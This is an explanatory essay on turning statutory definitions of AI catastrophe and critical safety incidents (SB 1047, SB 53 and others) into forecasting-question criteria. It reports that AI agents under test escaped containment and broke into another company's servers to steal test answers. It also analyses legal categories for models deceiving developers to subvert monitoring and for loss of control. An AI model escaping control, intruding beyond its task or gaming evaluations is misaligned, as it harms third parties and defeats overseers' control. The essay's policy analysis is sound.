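# Legal definitions of AI catastrophe and serious AI incidents as criteria for forecasting questions

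## How a forecasting question borrows a legal definition

Several governments have written definitions of serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) into law. Some set a number of casualties or a sum in dollars, and others list kinds of harm. Legislators wrote these definitions to regulate companies, but forecasters could also use them. A forecasting question needs an outcome that others can check afterwards, and nobody can check whether a "catastrophe" has happened until someone defines the term. A statute looks like a convenient source for a definition, since legislators have already argued over the wording and the thresholds.

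The laws come from three US states and the European Union. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, which an analysis by the California Legislature calls much narrower, became law on 29 September 2025. New York enacted its RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), and has since replaced the text with a version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on California's and New York's, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The EU's AI Act dates from July 2024 and, after amendments in 2026, will take full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in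 October 2026.

### The parts of a question

Metaculus is an online platform where thousands of people publish probabilities for future events and are scored on their accuracy. Most of its questions take the form "Will X happen by Y?" or "When will X happen?". Forecasters can revise their probabilities until the question closes. Once the outcome is known, the platform's staff resolve the question by declaring the answer. Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket are similar, but traders bet money by buying contracts that pay out if the event happens.

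A forecasting question that borrows a legal definition needs an event and a deadline. Schoenegger's *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (2021) is among the simplest. It opened on Metaculus on 21 December 2021, was due to close at the start of 2030, and resolved to 21 May 2024. Even this question needed a definition of "pass", because the EU did not publish the Act until July 2024. The deadline may apply to the event itself or to the evidence for it, which can appear years later. Metaculus lets some questions wait for conclusive evidence, while others must resolve on the day with the best information available.

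A question's resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether it ends Yes, No or without an answer. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract between the forecasters and the platform. The background text that accompanies a question informs forecasters but does not override the criteria. If two forecasters read the criteria carefully and still interpret the question differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. Their combined forecast will also be of little use, because it averages answers to two different questions.

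The criteria usually name a resolution source, which is the document, dataset or body used to decide the outcome. A question can be about the source's own statement or about a fact that the source reports. A checklist that Metaculus gives its moderators has an example of each. The first is about when the World Health Organization will announce the end of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the announcement is itself the event. The second is about whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record according to NASA. Here NASA is a reliable source of temperature data, and another agency's figures would do if it stopped publishing. Metaculus assumes that a question is about the facts and not the source unless the author specifies otherwise, and its staff will try to replace a source that has become defunct or inadequate.

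The last part is a rule for annulment, which means closing a question without an outcome and without scoring anyone's forecast. Since April 2023, Metaculus has resolved such questions as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and as Annulled when the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them. Both have the same effect on scores, so "annulment" here refers to either.

### Why "Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2030?" has no answer

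Suppose that in 2029 a criminal gang uses a chatbot to help write malicious code. The code shuts down a hospital network for a week, and 30 patients die who might have lived if the equipment had worked. One reader calls this a catastrophe caused by AI. Another objects that 30 deaths, about as many as in a bad bus crash, are too few to be a catastrophe, that the gang caused them, and that it could have written the code without help. A third asks who established that the patients would otherwise have lived. If the attack happens in June 2030 instead, readers could also disagree about whether "by 2030" means by the start or the end of that year, and the question names no source that could settle any of these disputes.

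Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the Clairvoyance Test, which they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who looked into the future could say definitively whether its criteria had been satisfied. One of the guidelines' examples of a question that struggles to pass is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The catastrophe question has the same problem, and more information would not fix it. A clairvoyant could know every event of the next few years and still not know whether to answer Yes.

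The guidelines recommend replacing the broad question with specific ones that can stand in for it. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil calls these stand-ins proxies and considers them harmless as long as they stay close to what the person asking cares about. A definition from a statute is one such proxy.

### Words, numbers and findings

Saying that a question "uses the SB 53 definition" is imprecise, because a question writer can take a law's wording, its numbers, or the findings of the body that applies it.

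A question writer can copy a law's wording, such as "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", into the resolution criteria. The platform's staff must then apply those phrases to the facts without the witnesses, expert evidence and appeals available to a court. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, though it makes exceptions for important ones. A copied definition can also leave out rules that limit it. In *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of SB 53 held by the online archive AGORA, the rule that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage appears several sections away from the definition it limits. The act also defines "critical safety incident" twice, once for companies' reports and once for whistleblowers. The two definitions differ, so even a question that cites the act by name may leave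 it unclear which one applies.

Borrowing only the numbers is easier. Under SB 53, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property damage above $1 billion. A question writer can attach these figures to an event described in plain language. Third parties can often count the deaths and sometimes measure the damage. But the figures don't help determine whether AI was responsible, which was the subject of most of the disagreement over the hospital attack. Leaving out part of the wording can also change the threshold. A question that requires "more than 50 deaths" sets a higher bar than SB 53, which also counts serious injuries.

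A question that borrows findings made under a law lets someone else decide whether an event meets the legal definition. Under SB 53, companies report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which must produce an annual report with anonymized totals from 2027. A question could resolve Yes if one of those reports includes at least one incident. Resolving it would take a minute or two, and readers would not disagree about the result. But forecasters would be predicting the contents of a report, so they would have to consider whether a company will report the event, whether Cal OES will review it in time, and how much the office will include in its summary.

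Metaculus is wary of questions that depend on an official body using particular words. Its checklist gives as a poor example a question about whether any part of the US government would conclude that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Hubei. Officials under pressure tend to choose vague or softened language, and forecasters then disagree about whether it is close enough to the question's wording. The checklist makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms, which should include a category in a statute. Using a statutory category avoids disputes over synonyms, but officials still face the same pressure, and an agency that would rather not use the formal term may say nothing.

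### What a definition is for

Legislators define terms to attach duties to them. California's definitions open with the words "for purposes of this chapter", and the chapter imposes duties on AI developers. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them. A large developer that fails in these duties can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. New York's replacement text, as published by the New York State Senate, has the same structure, with a shorter reporting deadline and a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The EU AI Act's *Article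 73* uses the term "serious incident" to define what providers of high-risk AI systems have to report. High-risk systems are those in the uses and products under the Act's strictest duties short of a ban.

A forecasting question has to establish whether something happened by a set date. California's term "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass casualties or great damage. That suits a law meant to make companies plan before anything goes wrong, but such a risk could exist for a decade without a single injury, so it makes little sense to ask whether one will "occur". "Critical safety incident" is closer to what a forecaster wants because it refers to events. But one of the four kinds of incident is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk, which doesn't require an injury either.

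Laws can also leave borderline cases undecided, but someone has to resolve a forecasting question when its deadline arrives. A company that is unsure whether an incident qualifies can report it anyway and amend the report later, and the Attorney General can decide that a doubtful case is not worth pursuing. Nobody then rules on whether the event met the definition. If the question's criteria require an official finding and there is none, the question resolves No.

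### False No and false Yes

The source named in a question's rules may refuse to confirm an event that occurred. Gil gives an example from outside AI, a contract on the prediction market Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a test missile that left its airspace by a certain date. The rules named the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation. North Korea launched the missile, but when Tradesports asked the department to confirm it, the department declined on national security grounds, and the contract resolved No. Tradesports' spokesman was right that traders had an obligation to know the rules, but the contract still resolved incorrectly.

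A false No is a question that resolves No even though the event its author meant to capture occurred. Criteria can favour No without anyone intending it. Metaculus notes that a high burden of proof, or evidence that takes a lot of research to find, makes a question more likely to resolve No.

The opposite error is a false Yes, where a question resolves Yes even though the intended event didn't happen. Broad definitions make this error more likely. The EU's list of serious incidents, which *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes in full, includes the death of one person and breaches of obligations meant to protect fundamental rights. These are good reasons to make a company file a report, but a question with "AI catastrophe" in its title would be misleading if it resolved Yes on any of them. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" among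 the common ways a technical question misses the uncertainty its author had in mind.

Wrongly resolving a question as No distorts forecasters' scores. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better. Someone who gave a 90% chance to an event that then happened should score 0.01. If the question wrongly resolves No, they score 0.81, and someone who said 10% gets the 0.01. Over hundreds of questions, a few such errors might average out. But there are few catastrophe questions, and a Yes on one of them would be rare, so a single wrong resolution could dominate the evidence about who forecasts them well.

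Users of forecasts suffer in a less visible way. Let *p* be the chance that the event happens by the deadline, *a* the chance that the question resolves No if it does happen, and *b* the chance that it resolves Yes if it does not. Leaving annulment aside, the chance of a Yes is

P(Yes) = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and the question's source would fail to confirm it 60% of the time but never raises a false alarm, the right forecast is 4%. A minister who reads only the question's title will think the danger is less than half as likely as it is. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, and the source never misses one but has a 5% chance of a false Yes when none occurs, the right forecast is about 6%, and about five of those six percentage points come from false alarms. A small rate of false alarms matters more when the event is rarer, and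 the events in these statutes ought to be rare.

Gil argues that forecasters who foresee a gap between the criteria and the intended event will forecast the criteria, so the person who asked gets an answer to a different question. If they don't foresee the gap, their forecasts remain informative, but they take the loss. He thinks this second case mostly describes the missile contract, since traders seem to have priced the chance of a launch and assumed it would be confirmed. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a similar episode on Kalshi, in which many traders lost real money because the detailed rules did not match the headline question.

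Annulling a question avoids a wrong answer, but people who have spent hours on it get nothing for their work, and that prospect discourages them from taking on the next one. The alternative is to let a trusted person judge by the spirit of the question. Metaculus does this for some of its most important questions, which it assigns to a Resolution Council, an individual or small group with authority to decide. Gil thinks looser criteria and a good judge may work better where strict criteria are likely to miss the point, although forecasters must then guess how the judge will think. Borrowing a definition from a statute generally makes a question more likely to be resolved by its letter.

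A sensible standard for any of these arrangements is that two careful people would resolve the question the same way, on time, and in line with what happened. Anyone who read the missile contract's rules would have resolved it as No, on schedule, but that answer didn't match what happened. A panel of experts with no written criteria might well have resolved the missile question correctly, but two such panels could easily disagree about the hospital.

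## California's vetoed SB 1047 and its definition of critical harm

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses had passed it by the end of August. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against "critical harm". The final definition is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled version sent to the governor. The definition covers four kinds of harm, and an event counts only if a "covered model", or a copy or modified version of one, "caused or materially enabled" it. A covered model is one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, with lower thresholds for models made by further training a covered model.

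### The four kinds of harm

The definition begins with the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties. The bill gives no number for "mass casualties". An engineered virus that killed 10,000 people would clearly qualify, but a nerve agent that killed six and injured 200 is harder to classify, because "casualties" usually includes the injured. This part also has no alternative threshold in dollars, so it would exclude a radiological device that closed a port for a year and cost billions but hurt nobody.

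Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure count as critical harm if they cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and if the model either carried out the attack or gave "precise instructions" for it. The bill does not define damage, so an attack on a hospital chain that caused $100 million in repairs and $600 million in lost revenue would meet the dollar threshold only if lost revenue counts. The harm can also come from a series of attacks, so someone has to decide which attacks belong together and how to treat a series that begins before a question's deadline and continues after it.

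The bill defines "critical infrastructure" by the effect that its loss would have on security, the economy, public health or safety "in the state", meaning California. An attack that blacked out Poland would not obviously qualify. That limit is reasonable in a state law, but most people who ask about AI catastrophes also care about harm outside California.

The part about autonomous conduct is the hardest to apply. It covers mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would be a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A model may have no mental state, and the bill does not make clear whether readers should imagine one.

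Suppose a model that controls insulin pumps miscalculates the doses and kills 300 patients. A person who gave those doses in order to kill would be guilty of murder, so if readers assume that intent, almost any lethal malfunction qualifies. If they instead ask whether the model behaved as a murderous or reckless person would, an arithmetic error probably doesn't qualify. Readers would need the model's logs to judge its behavior, and the developer may not release them.

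The last category is "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. This clause is open to dispute, since nobody can say what is comparable to mass casualties without knowing how many casualties that is. But if a question writer deletes it, the question could wrongly resolve No after events that might qualify only under this clause, such as the closed port, the Polish blackout, or a disaster the drafters failed to imagine.

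### Causation and exclusions

The bill does not define "materially enabled". A court would probably start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the model. The bill also excludes three groups of harms:

- harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere
- harms from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to what that software could do
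- harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable

In the earlier example, a gang used a chatbot to attack a hospital network, and 30 people died. Anyone resolving a question with this definition would have to decide whether 30 deaths count as mass casualties, whether the hospitals are critical infrastructure, whether the chatbot gave precise instructions, and whether the gang could have found the same help online. They would also have to find out which chatbot the gang used and how much it cost to train. The bill relies on the developer's own reasonable assessment of that cost, and a forecaster reading the news can't question the developer about it as a regulator can.

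### How the definition changed

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined critical harm indirectly, as any of the harms that a model with a "hazardous capability" could be used to enable. By mid-April the Legislature had amended the bill three times without changing the list of harms. The largest revision came in June, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains the reasons for it.

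| | Introduced, February 2024 | Committee's proposal, June 2024 | Passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the model | Harm "significantly more difficult to cause" without it | Caused or enabled | Caused or materially enabled |
| Weapons | Mass casualties | Mass casualties | Mass casualties |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or $500 million | Same, but the model must conduct the attack or give precise instructions |
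| Autonomous conduct | $500 million; any violation of the Penal Code | Mass casualties or $500 million; a serious or violent felony | Mass casualties or $500 million; a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
| Public information | No separate exclusion | Excluded if publicly accessible | Excluded if reasonably accessible to an ordinary person |

The committee disliked the original test, which asked whether the harm would have been significantly more difficult to cause without AI, because it could let obvious cases escape. For example, if a robot went on a stabbing spree, the test might not be met because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee replaced the test with the exclusion for public information, but admitted that this was imperfect, partly because information found online might itself have come from another advanced AI.

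Under the February text, a cyberattack that killed thousands but did little financial damage could have counted only as a harm of comparable severity. Later amendments closed this large gap by adding mass casualties to the cyberattack and autonomous-conduct clauses.

The later changes were less helpful to a forecaster. Under the committee's June wording, readers had to classify the conduct by the crime it would be if a human did it "with the requisite mental state". They could therefore assume intent, which settles the main dispute over the insulin pumps. The enrolled bill dropped those words. It still limits the kinds of crime that count, but it no longer specifies whose state of mind, real or hypothetical, a reader should consider.

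The California Legislature amended the bill ten times. A question written in May 2024 about "critical harm as defined in SB 1047" would therefore have changed meaning by September, unless its author had specified the version or copied the text.

### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, returned the bill unsigned on 29 September. He objected mainly that it used cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be at least as dangerous as large ones. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and would have applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He agreed with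 Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's point about small models applies to any forecasting question that borrows the bill's definition of critical harm, though he did not criticize the definition itself. If a cheap, specialized biology model helped someone cause an epidemic, the deaths would not count as critical harm under the bill, because the model would not be a covered one. A question writer who wants to know about AI catastrophes in general should copy the list of harms but not the training thresholds.

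### Two questions about a bill that never became law

In early September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, someone could have asked whether California's Attorney General would find under the bill that a critical harm had occurred by the end of 2030. The Attorney General may have seemed a safe choice of source because the office would have enforced the bill and received companies' incident reports.

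The question could resolve Yes only if the bill became law and a catastrophe happened. A forecaster who thought the bill had a 50% chance of becoming law, and that a catastrophe had a 10% chance whether or not it did, could not reasonably have forecast more than 5%. The veto reduced the right forecast to zero without changing the danger from AI. Unless the platform annulled it, the question would then have stayed open for six years with No as the only possible answer. Metaculus' practice of replacing a defunct source would not have helped much. The nearest replacement is Cal OES, which receives reports under SB 53, but that law has different thresholds and a different list of incidents.

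Even if Newsom had signed the bill, the question would not have been a good one. The enrolled bill did not require the Attorney General to announce that a critical harm had occurred. The office could have sued a developer for violating the act, but a court could find a violation, such as a missing safety protocol, when no critical harm had occurred. A critical harm could also occur even if the developer had complied with the act. Developers would have had to report "artificial intelligence safety incidents", events that increase the *risk* of critical harm, but only for their own models and copies under their control. If a criminal downloaded an openly released model and used it to cause a critical harm, the developer might have had nothing to report.

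The bill's June draft offered a more promising source for resolving forecasting questions. It would have created a state body, the Frontier Model Division, to publish anonymized versions of companies' incident reports and issue guidance on which AI events were likely to amount to a state of emergency. The Legislature removed the division before passing the bill, so a question written in June that named it as a source would have lost that source even if Newsom had signed.

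A forecasting question that copied the bill's wording, without depending on its enactment, would still have been usable after the veto. Even the clauses that refer to state agencies mostly still work. The $500 million damage threshold rises each year from 2026 with a consumer price index that California's Department of Industrial Relations publishes, so anyone can calculate the current figure. Another agency was supposed to set a new computing threshold for covered models from 2027. Because of the veto it never will, but under the bill's text the old threshold applies until a new one is set.

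Because SB 1047 was vetoed, no one has authority to interpret its definition of critical harm when a forecasting question copies it. Had the bill become law, a state agency would have issued annual guidance on preventing critical harms, and courts might eventually have ruled on what "mass casualties" means. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care that others could trace critical harms back to their models, which would have given a question's resolvers some of the evidence they need. Without the law, the forecasting platform's staff would have to interpret the terms and find the evidence themselves. They could do so if a model acting on its own shut down California's power grid and thousands of people died, but for a smaller disaster, two careful people could easily reach different answers.

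### Would SB 1047 have covered the 2026 hacks?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their containment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. State officials decided that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. In September, Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that he believed SB 1047 would have covered it, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Wiener wrote both bills and was running for Congress at the time, so he had reasons to defend the stronger one, but his claim can be checked against the bill's text.

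The hack was not a critical harm under SB 1047. Nothing in Mission Local's account suggests mass casualties or damage near $500 million, and Hugging Face would be hard to classify as critical infrastructure. A question that used the bill's definition should have stayed open after the hack, and anyone who had read the definition would have had little reason to dispute that.

Wiener's claim is much stronger if he meant the duty to report safety incidents. The enrolled bill lists four ways such an incident can occur, and two of them fit this case well: a covered model acting on its own in a way that no user requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, which nobody had asked them to do, and the controls meant to contain them failed. The bill also does not exempt incidents that begin during a company's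 own tests.

The incident would have qualified only if OpenAI's model met the training thresholds and the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the hack revealed an existing danger without adding to it. The state could have replied that agents loose on another company's servers are more dangerous than agents in a sealed test. This dispute would hardly have arisen under the February draft, because a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a covered model was enough, without proof of increased risk.

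Wiener may also have had the bill's other duties in mind. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill could have led to mandatory audits and further measures against loss of control. Those duties did not depend on an incident, so if OpenAI's model met the thresholds, they would have applied to it before anything went wrong.

If the hack did count as a safety incident, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it to the Attorney General, from when it had enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. The Attorney General would not have had to tell anyone else. A question about whether a company had reported an incident under SB 1047 could therefore have resolved No even though the company had filed a report.

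## California's SB 53: catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, became law exactly a year after Newsom vetoed the first. It uses the terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" in place of "critical harm". Forecasters who use either term need to understand both, because one kind of critical safety incident is a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

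### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to great harm. The harm is great enough if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or if property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. It must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

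- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". A lawyer would probably take "foreseeable" to mean that a reasonable developer could have anticipated the risk and "material" to mean that it was more than trivial, but readers could easily disagree about whether a one-in-10,000 chance qualifies. "Materially contribute" seems looser than SB 1047's "caused or materially enabled". A model that made an attack much deadlier could have contributed to the deaths even if the attackers would have gone ahead without it.

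The casualty threshold is easier to apply. It is most naturally read as the total of deaths and serious injuries, so 20 deaths and 35 serious injuries would be enough. SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury" either, but a number that leaves some cases unclear is still better than SB 1047's "mass casualties", which had no number.

The property threshold covers "tangible or intangible" property, so stolen cryptocurrency could count as well as a wrecked building. It is less clear whether lost revenue counts. Lost share value does not. If a hack costs a company $300 million to repair and its market value falls by $4 billion, the damage is $300 million. The act does not adjust the $1 billion threshold for inflation, whereas SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million threshold. The definition also does not require the harm to affect California, so a blackout in Poland could qualify if it injured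 enough people.

Question writers should copy these thresholds from the statute, because summaries are unreliable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) at one point gives the threshold as "more than 50 deaths", which leaves out injuries. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) refers to "economic damages", which would include lost revenue. The news site CalMatters calls catastrophic risk "an instance" in which AI can kill people, as if it were an event rather than a risk.

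The definition also excludes harm from information that a model outputs, if the public can find it in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". (A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data.) This wording fixes a problem that legislators had noticed in SB 1047, where the information online might have come from another AI. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the US armed forces used a frontier model in a strike that killed hundreds of people, a resolver would have to decide whether the strike was lawful, and courts can take years to decide that. Harm from a model combined with other software is excluded too, if the model did not materially contribute.

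The list of covered conduct leaves a larger gap than any of the exclusions. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The gang's chatbot-assisted attack on the hospital network would probably fall outside the definition even if it had killed 3,000 patients instead of 30, because people directed it, nobody made one of the listed types of weapon, and the model did not evade anyone's control. SB 1047 could have covered that attack if the chatbot gave precise instructions.

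The list of crimes is also short: it includes murder but not manslaughter, and theft but not arson. If a model killed people through something like recklessness, readers would still have to imagine a state of mind for it, as they would have under SB 1047.

### A risk and its materialization

The question "Will a catastrophic risk occur by 2030?" is ambiguous because it could be about a danger or an outcome. If it is about a danger, someone could answer Yes today. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes that several companies said that year that their models posed updated risks of enabling biological threats. If those risks were foreseeable and material, catastrophic risk already existed before the act took effect in January 2026. Someone who took the question to be about an outcome could still answer No in 2030 because no disaster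 had happened.

Most people who ask about catastrophes want to know about the outcome. The closest match in the act is one of its four kinds of critical safety incident, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The act does not define "materialization", but the natural reading is that a listed kind of conduct has led to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026) read it this way in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

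Suppose a model gives expert help with a nerve agent that could have killed thousands, but the release is botched and kills four people. The stronger reading is that no catastrophic risk materialized, because the definition refers to a risk of mass harm, and mass harm didn't happen. The wording still leaves some room to argue that the risk did materialize and that the four deaths are the resulting harm.

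The foreseeability requirement causes the opposite problem. If a model kills 1,000 people in a way nobody could have anticipated, then strictly speaking there was no catastrophic risk to materialize. Few people would want a question to resolve No for that reason. A question writer can avoid both problems by leaving out "foreseeable and material risk" and asking whether the listed conduct caused harm above the threshold.

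### The four kinds of critical safety incident

| Kind of incident | Harm that must occur |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury of at least one person |
| Materialization of a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury of at least one person |
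| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. When stolen weights or loss of control leads to an injury, the injury doesn't have to be serious for the event to count as a critical safety incident. For example, it would count if a frontier model escaped its operator's control and a warehouse robot it was running broke someone's wrist. A question about whether a critical safety incident will occur could therefore resolve Yes because of a broken wrist, which would be misleading if the question's title described a catastrophe.

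The last amendments to SB 53 narrowed the definition so that stolen weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The Assembly committee lists this among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Singer and Phillips-Robins call the result a high bar and warn that governments may learn less that would help them deal with future harms. The change does help forecasters, because outsiders may never hear about a theft of weights that hurts nobody, while an injury at least leaves a victim and perhaps a medical record.

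The act's separate definition for whistleblowers, which AGORA reproduces, remained broader. It includes thefts of model weights that lead only to property damage and applies to any foundation model, including those below the computing threshold.

Neither version defines "loss of control". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, points out that there is no agreed method for evaluating it. The institute also compares "critical safety incident" with the reportable incidents in a 2022 federal cybersecurity law, a category that still had no settled definition four years after the law passed. Readers might disagree about whether the warehouse example is a loss of control or an ordinary software fault.

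Deception is harder still to establish. The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its own developer, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Deception during a test of something else can therefore count. Arnold and Llerena applied these conditions to the Hugging Face intrusion and found each uncertain, especially the increase in catastrophic risk. They argue that the conditions are in the wrong order, because a developer must know whether its model deceived it, and how dangerous that was, before it has to report anything, yet reports are supposed to help produce that knowledge. A resolver outside the company would know even less. This is the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no actual harm to people or property, and careful people are more likely to disagree about it than about the other kinds.

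### Who must report, and by when

The duty to report applies to every frontier developer, which includes anyone who has started training a model that will take more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the developer's fine-tuning and other later training. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned with another 2 × 10^25 is therefore over the threshold.

The duty to report incidents applies to frontier developers regardless of revenue, though Singer and Phillips-Robins describe it as applying to large developers. The act's civil penalty for failing to report does depend on revenue, because it applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model and did not report an incident would break the law but face no fine under the act.

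The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. If an incident happens on 20 December 2029 and the developer discovers it on 1 March 2030, the report is due by 16 March. A question about whether an incident *occurred* in 2029 should stay open until that report is filed, but a question about whether a company *reported* one in 2029 should resolve No.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. This could be the police or another public safety agency, so the most urgent warnings may not go to Cal OES at first. The 15-day duty probably still applies afterwards, but the act makes it "subject to" the 24-hour rule without specifying how the two rules interact.

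The report can be brief. Cal OES has to collect the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also submit reports, through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the office only has to review developers' reports. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws don't specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. A report could therefore show that a company believed an incident qualified without giving anyone a way to check whether it did.

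Some reports may never reach California. Cal OES can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to the state's, and a developer can then choose to follow that rule instead. The federal rule need not require any notice to California, so an incident could be missing from the Cal OES records used to resolve a question even though the developer had obeyed the law.

### Sixty people injured by a smaller model

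Suppose an AI agent breaks into a chemical plant's control system without human direction and releases chlorine, seriously injuring 60 people. It runs on an openly available model whose training took 4 × 10^25 operations. This is not a critical safety incident under the reporting definition because the model is not a frontier model, even though enough people were injured and an unsupervised cyberattack is on the list of conduct.

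If the developer has never trained a larger model, it isn't a frontier developer and the act's reporting rules don't apply to it. If it has trained one, the act encourages but doesn't require it to report the attack. In that case the attack also meets the whistleblower definition, because that definition covers smaller models from frontier developers, so a question about a "critical safety incident as defined in SB 53" would have two defensible answers.

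Resolvers might also struggle to find out how much computing power a model's training took. The act requires developers to publish a new model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not this figure. Unless the developer disclosed it, resolvers would need an outside estimate, and an estimate close to 10^26 operations would not establish whether the model exceeded the act's threshold.

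This kind of event is plausible. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that DeepSeek's models fell below the threshold in 2025, although US government testers found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's legislators acknowledged this limit in the act's findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation.

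### $1.2 billion lost to many frauds

Suppose that copies of an agent built on a frontier model spend eight months impersonating banks, with no human supervision. They trick 40,000 people into sending an average of $30,000 each, for a total of $1.2 billion. Money is property, and the list of conduct includes theft by false pretense. But if these are 40,000 separate incidents, none comes near $1 billion, and the answer is No. The frauds don't fit any other kind of critical safety incident either, because nobody was injured and the agents deceived their victims rather than their developer.

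It is unclear whether the frauds are separate incidents, because the act does not define "single incident". A reader could argue that the whole campaign is one incident because one operator started it with one instruction. Courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which slightly supports this argument. But SB 53 lacks SB 1047's explicit wording that allowed damage from a series of cyberattacks to count together. No is the better answer for frauds with different victims, dates and payments. If the agents had instead broken into one payment network and emptied all 40,000 accounts overnight, the answer would be Yes.

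A question about total losses from AI fraud should cover all losses over a set period, because the statutory test could miss many small thefts that add up to a much larger total.

### One death after a theft of weights

In a hypothetical case, a thief copies a frontier model's weights, removes the model's safeguards and sells the copy to someone who uses it to plan a poisoning that kills one person. The theft is a critical safety incident if it "results in" the death. The 50-person threshold and the exclusion for public information don't apply, because both belong to the definition of catastrophic risk. But the claim that the theft led to the death would be weaker if the buyer could have found the same instructions in a library.

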